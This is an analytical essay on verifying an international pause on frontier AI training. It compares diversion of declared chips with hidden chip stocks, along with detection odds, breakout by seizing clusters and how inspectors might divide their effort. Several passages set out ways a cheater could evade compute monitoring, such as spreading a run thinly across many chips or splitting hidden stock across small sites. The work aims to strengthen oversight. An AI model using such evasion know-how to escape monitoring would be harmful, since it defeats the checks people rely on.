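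A median error of about 15% is sometimes quoted for past estimates of hidden assets. This figure is hard to trace to any published data, so it's unclear which countries, assets and years it covers. The nearest published figure comes from an article in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, and measures how often intelligence agencies were right about the spread of nuclear weapons technology. By the article's calculations, British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while those from continental Europe were wrong half the time. This is a good record for the British and American agencies, but it doesn't show how far their estimates of hidden stocks were from the true numbers.

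Even if the median error was 15%, half the errors were larger, and some may have been much larger. The American target list in 1991 included at most a tenth of Iraq's nuclear sites, an error of about 90%. Assets that stayed hidden also don't count against the agencies, because researchers can score an estimate only if the true number later becomes known.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Suppose the hypothetical country has 1 million declared H100e and 20,000 hidden ones. If agencies knew about the hidden stock and misjudged its size by 15%, they would be off by 3,000 H100e, which would hardly matter. If they misjudged the country's total by 15%, they would be off by about 150,000 H100e, enough for nine reference runs at once.

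Negotiators should ask agencies for a range rather than rely on the 15% figure. They should also ask how likely it is that the agencies have missed a site of a given size.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Some differences between AI and nuclear inspections help AI inspectors. Only a few companies make AI chips, and each chip can have a serial number, whereas a country with uranium ore can produce its own nuclear material. A training cluster also uses a lot of power for as long as it runs, while a small centrifuge plant uses much less and a stock of enriched uranium needs almost none. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the agreement controls all new chips, inspectors need to search only for chips that already existed when it began.

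Other differences help the cheater. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Tehran, but AI training leaves no comparable trace in a building. If the operator removes the servers first, inspectors may find only an empty hall with unusually large power and cooling systems. That would justify more questions but wouldn't prove what the chips had done.

A building that holds undeclared chips may not have been used for forbidden training. An undeclared stock of weapons-grade uranium is serious evidence of a weapons programme because the material has few civilian uses, but AI chips have many lawful uses, and an owner might leave them off the register to avoid tax, customs duties or export controls. Inspectors would still have found a breach of the registration rules, but they would need to examine the chips and their records to learn whether anyone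 had trained a forbidden model.

The largest difference from nuclear inspections is that the owner of a trained model can copy the file to another country before inspectors reach the site. Inspectors can seal or remove enriched uranium and measure how much a plant has made. Finding a hidden cluster early in a run can prevent the violation, but finding it a day after the run ends may do little more than prove that the violation took place. For the reference run, the search therefore has to find the site during construction or within 180 days of the chips starting work.

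## The two routes compared on hardware and on detection

A cheater choosing between diversion and undeclared chips would weigh how many chips each route offers and how soon inspectors would notice. Both depend on the country and the pause, so this comparison uses one example throughout. Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 H100e, inspectors cannot explain 5% of those chips' use, and chip accounting misses additional chips equal to 1.5% of the declared stock.

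The figures are illustrative. The 5% matches Clymer's accounting target in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, and the 1.5% matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of existing chips that two cooperating governments would fail to trace.

### How many chips each route offers

Diversion, the unexplained use of declared chips, provides at most 50,000 H100e, and hiding provides 15,000. The reference run of 10^26 FLOP needs 16,200 H100e for 180 days at 40% utilisation. Diversion could therefore support three such runs at once, while the hidden chips would take 194 days to finish one.

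This overstates the advantage of diversion, because disguising the training wastes computing. With the losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the run would need between 22,500 and 52,000 H100e to finish within 180 days, so at the upper figure even 50,000 diverted chips would miss the deadline. Hidden chips need no disguise, but spreading them over several small sites might require 30% more computing, an illustrative figure from Scher and Thiergart. The 15,000 hidden chips would then take about 250 days.

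Now suppose the pause cuts permitted computing to 100,000 H100e, and inspectors confirm that the other 900,000 declared chips stay off. Diversion then provides only 5,000 H100e, which would need at least 1.6 years to finish the reference run. The hidden stock remains 15,000 H100e, because switching off declared chips does not affect undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues argue for tracking down old chips on related grounds, saying that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the world's stock.

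The cut helps only if the 900,000 chips are off. If inspectors wrongly certified 1% of them as off, the cheater would gain another 9,000 H100e. This should be one of the easier mistakes to avoid, since a chip that draws no power can't compute.

### What changes the ranking

Diversion offers more chips than hiding when this condition holds:

share of the declared stock left running > share missed by chip accounting / share of use unexplained

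In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5% / 5%, or 30%. The two routes offer the same number of chips when 300,000 H100e are running.

| H100e left running | Diversion offers | Time to 10^26 FLOP by diversion | Hiding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 days | 15,000 |
| 500,000 | 25,000 | 117 days | 15,000 |
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 194 days | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.6 years | 15,000 |
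| 10,000 | 500 | 16 years | 15,000 |

The unexplained share matters just as much, and 5% may be optimistic. Even with power readings and the strictest added checks that Kimpson and colleagues considered, hidden work could still equal 5.9% of what the chips can do at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a training run would need about 15% of the chips to do that much work.

| Share of use unexplained | Diversion offers, 1,000,000 running | Diversion offers, 100,000 running |
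|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 15% | 150,000 | 15,000 |

In the last row, diversion still matches hiding after a 90% cut. An inspectorate with only power meters could not assume that a deep cut had dealt with diversion.

Inspectors can reduce the unexplained share by having operators run the same declared work on fewer chips and switch off the rest. In Kimpson and colleagues' calculation, hidden work can use no more than the energy that could pass as honest use and the machine time that declared work leaves free. Running fewer chips reduces that free time and removes the uncertainty about how much power idle machines draw.

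The third quantity is the share of chips that accounting misses. The right-hand column assumes that 5% of declared use is unexplained.

| Hidden chips, as a share of declared stock | Hiding offers | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Diversion offers more only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.6 years | 100,000 running |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 194 days | 300,000 running |
| 3% | 30,000 | 98 days | 600,000 running |
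| 5% | 50,000 | 59 days | 1,000,000 running |

The 3% is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of the share of the world's computing power that smugglers moved into China. The 5% is Clymer's guess at what a government might keep in secret data centres. If he is right, a government could get at least as many chips by hiding them as by diverting them from permitted clusters, no matter how many the pause leaves running.

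### Diversion can touch a third of the country's chips

Diversion needs no new chips, but it may involve many existing ones. The reference run would occupy 16,200 H100e if a cheater took all of each chip's time, but it would be spread across about 325,000 if the cheater took only 5%.

A single round of random readings would find about the same number of chips training in either case. A 1% sample contains 10,000 chips. In the concentrated case, about 160 of them are training all the time. In the thin case, about 3,250 are involved, but only 5% of those, or about 160, are training at any moment.

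Repeated rounds would distinguish the concentrated run from the thin one. The concentrated run shows up on the same 160 chips every time. If the timing of the thin run is random, 20 rounds would catch about 2,100 different chips training at least once, probably at many sites and under several operators. Each additional operator would have to join in or fail to notice.

A whole-site power meter works best against a run that fills the site. A run spread thinly across many sites would have to get past compute accounting at each of them, and its 325,000 chips would have to exchange data, which an interconnect limit is meant to prevent. A cheater would therefore probably choose something in between, such as a run on a few hundred racks.

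### How the chances of detection compare

**Access.** Inspectors already know where declared clusters are. Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site continuously, and suggest that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. To enter an undeclared building, inspectors need a lead and a right of entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, and the country has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no country has ever requested such an inspection.

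Inspectors' access advantage at declared clusters is smallest in military and intelligence data centres. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites replace some visits by foreign inspectors with automated checks, and a government that wanted to divert chips would have the most control over those sites.

Monitoring can detect covert training on a declared cluster within hours. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a site-wide meter, the detector caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. Against the next most effective disguise, it caught 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all 200 within six hours. Results might be worse in a real data centre.

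How quickly a search finds hidden chips depends on the size of the sites. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, and that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100e. They say it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 H100e could be found. Intelligence services would probably find 15,000 hidden H100e in one building, but might miss them if a cheater split them across 15 buildings.

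Honest operators will sometimes set off false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues measured a regular ripple in the power draw of a single A100, caused by the card's own power management, and they expect that servers dedicated to reading prompts could also show a training-like cycle. Their simulations produced only three false alarms in 2,000 site-days of honest operation. An inspector already on site can investigate an alarm the same afternoon.

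A search for hidden chips also produces false alarms, such as an apparent shortfall of chips caused by bad sales records, or a cold store that looks like a data centre. These are harder to resolve because each may require a visit that the host government resents, and an agreement might allow only a few visits a year.

A hidden site needs builders, suppliers and technicians who would have no other reason to be there. A permitted cluster already has these people, and a state diverting it to covert training may need to tell only those who schedule the work and write the declarations. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If, for illustration, each accomplice had a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance that at least one would report it would be 18% with 20 accomplices and 87% with 200.

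Once inspectors reach a cluster, hiding chips is much riskier for the cheater than misusing a permitted cluster, because an undeclared cluster above the registration threshold is itself a violation, whatever its chips were doing. An alarm at a declared cluster may have an innocent cause, and even confirmed training may be an approved run.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of increasing severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate the point in question, demand more intrusive checks at that cluster, order it to pause, and impose partial penalties. These steps suit declared clusters because a day's pause harms an honest operator much less than an accusation of cheating would. If a government refuses to cooperate at either kind of site, the agreement could let inspectors treat the refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can.

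These differences make covert training easier to detect at a declared cluster, but easier to prove at an undeclared site once inspectors have found it. A government that expects rivals to act only on firm proof might therefore prefer misusing a declared cluster, since it could dispute an alarm for months.

### Open seizure of the declared clusters

A government could also openly expel the inspectors, take over the declared clusters and train a forbidden model before other countries could stop it. Arms-control specialists call this breakout. The table assumes 40% utilisation and chips that work together as one cluster.

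| H100e seized | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 20,000 | 1.5 days | 146 days |

The first row is a limiting case, because a country's chips are of different kinds and sit in many buildings, and an interconnect limit may slow the connections between racks. The second row could describe one very large site, so it is a better guide to what a government could do soon after a seizure.

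A deeper cut in permitted computing does not help much here. In the example, the 900,000 chips switched off under the pause are still in their racks, and a government could switch them back on.

Other countries would learn of a seizure at once if their inspectors were on site, so the problem is how fast they could respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Their enforcement measures start with diplomacy and sanctions, which are unlikely to take effect within 29 days. They hope that gathering chips in known places will deter a seizure by making the chips easier for other countries to disable.

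The draft also mentions a remote switch that would let the treaty's Executive Council turn chips off. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and make proactive decisions by consensus. If using the switch counted as such a decision, a member that had seized its own clusters could veto its use.

Chips that stop working unless somebody renews their permission would avoid the veto. Buterin's proposed weekly signatures would work this way, but a week is too long if a million H100e can finish the reference run in three days. With daily signatures, the same chips could complete about a third of the run before their permission expired. Inspectors could also take the fast cables that connect the racks and store them in another country, so the government would have to find replacements before starting the run.

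Having fewer chips is the most reliable protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that dismantling them wasn't clearly worth losing all permitted AI services.

### Setting the two error limits together

A cheater can combine the two routes, so negotiators should limit the total number of chips the two could supply together. In the example, that total is 65,000 H100e when every declared chip is running, enough for four reference runs. After the cut to 100,000 declared chips running, the total is 20,000, made up of 5,000 diverted chips and 15,000 hidden ones. Neither group could finish a reference run in 180 days on its own, but together they have enough computing power to do so.

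To rule out the reference run, the total has to stay below 16,200:

(share unexplained × H100e running) + hidden H100e < 16,200

Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold on each route, which would allow 8,100 H100e for each. Negotiators could also divide it unevenly, since an even split could be wasteful if one error is much easier to reduce than the other. The next table gives the largest number of declared chips that could run without exceeding the joint limit.

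| Share of use unexplained | 1.5% of stock hidden | 0.8% hidden | 0.5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,000 | 164,000 | 224,000 |
| 2% | 60,000 | 410,000 | 560,000 |
| 1% | 120,000 | 820,000 | All 1,000,000 |

If 1.5% of the stock is hidden, the missing chips use up nearly the whole allowance, and the country could run only 24,000 H100e at the 5% accounting target. If better chip accounting cut the hidden share to 0.8%, the country could run almost seven times as many. Governments that want to keep their AI services therefore have a commercial reason to open their old sales records.

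The joint limit stops a run of 10^26 FLOP from finishing in 180 days, but a cheater could still finish it over a longer period. No realistic pair of error limits would rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only about 160 H100e for 180 days. Inspectors depend on the chance of catching somebody who attempts a run that small.

### Which route researchers worry about more

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the greater worry as dangerous training needs less computing. They argue that monitoring of declared chips should hold up, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can shut a cluster down if their checks leave doubts, but that hidden sites get harder to find as they shrink.

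Koopmanschap and Barten also put a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden today. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its records to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Most of that million probably belong to ordinary small owners, so the figure is not an estimate of how many chips are in secret clusters.

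Nuclear history supports their concern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones until governments strengthened the system. Scher and colleagues call it a "significant challenge" to show that a country has no secret project on undeclared chips, especially if its government undermines its own search for them.

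Scher and Thiergart see more trouble at the declared clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they conclude that it "appears difficult" to prove that known chips are not doing a large training run. Chip readings may fail against a determined government, and checking work by re-running it requires computers that both sides trust. They do think inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites immediately, with little more than visits and cameras.

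Clymer thought training would hardly slow unless inspectors had much stricter checks than the prototypes available when he wrote, though he later became more hopeful about building them.

The researchers disagree less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about what happens when checks fail. Koopmanschap and Barten can treat declared clusters as manageable because they allow for a complete shutdown. Scher and Thiergart, like Clymer, look for checks that work while the chips keep running. A government willing to switch off doubtful clusters should therefore worry more about hidden chips, while one that insists on keeping its AI services has to worry about diversion first, at least until the checks improve.

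The case for the first view also gets stronger over time. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, after one year the 15,000 hidden chips could match nearly three of today's reference runs at once. Inspectors can respond to such progress at declared clusters by tightening checks or allowing fewer chips to run, but they can't do either for chips they haven't found.

### How an inspectorate might divide its effort

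A cheater will tend to pick the route with the weaker check, so improving the stronger check may achieve nothing. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a diverted reference run and a 30% chance of catching a hidden one. Raising the 30% to 50% helps, but raising the 90% to 95% changes nothing, because the cheater hides the chips anyway. Baker and colleagues allow for an exception when one route costs much more. A company that can't afford $500 million of secret chips may divert declared ones despite the worse odds, so checks on private operators should focus more on diversion.

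If a million H100e are running, reducing the unexplained share from 5% to 4% takes 10,000 H100e away from a cheater. If the number running is cut by 90%, the same improvement takes away only 1,000. Halving the hidden stock takes away 7,500 in both cases.

Inspectors should divide their effort differently in the first months. A declared cluster that stays off until checks are ready has no computing time to divert, but a chip that disappears before the first count may never be accounted for. Most inspectors should therefore start by recording serial numbers, guarding the large sites and tracing sales. They can move to checking use as clusters restart.

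Permanent posts at declared sites could take up much of the inspection staff. If the country had 50 such sites, each with two inspectors on duty day and night, they would need about 500 people, since one round-the-clock post takes about five. If the country gathered its chips into 20 sites, 200 would be enough, and the other 300 could search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body demand such consolidation. They also propose closer monitoring of data centres that companies used for frontier training, since these are the best equipped for a forbidden run.

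Scher catalogued 28 checks for restrictions on AI research. Among those for finding secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence work on known high-risk targets, intelligence work to identify unknown ones, and interviews with researchers and officials. The ranking is informal and compares checks only within each group, so it doesn't show how to divide spending between finding secret projects and checking declared chips.

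Whistleblower programmes deserve funding before money is split between detecting the two kinds of cheating, because an insider can report either. Scher cites the US programme for financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which matters most when the cheater is a government.

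Once the first count is complete, with a million H100e running, inspectors could reasonably spend about two-thirds of their remaining effort on how declared chips are used and one-third on missing chips and hidden sites. After a 90% cut in running chips, those proportions should be roughly reversed. These fractions are a judgement based on the example, and real error rates could change them substantially. In either case, a small team should stay free for short-notice inspections. The inspectorate should also review the split whenever clusters restart, because at 5% unexplained use, a cheater could divert another 5,000 H100e for every 100,000 restarted.
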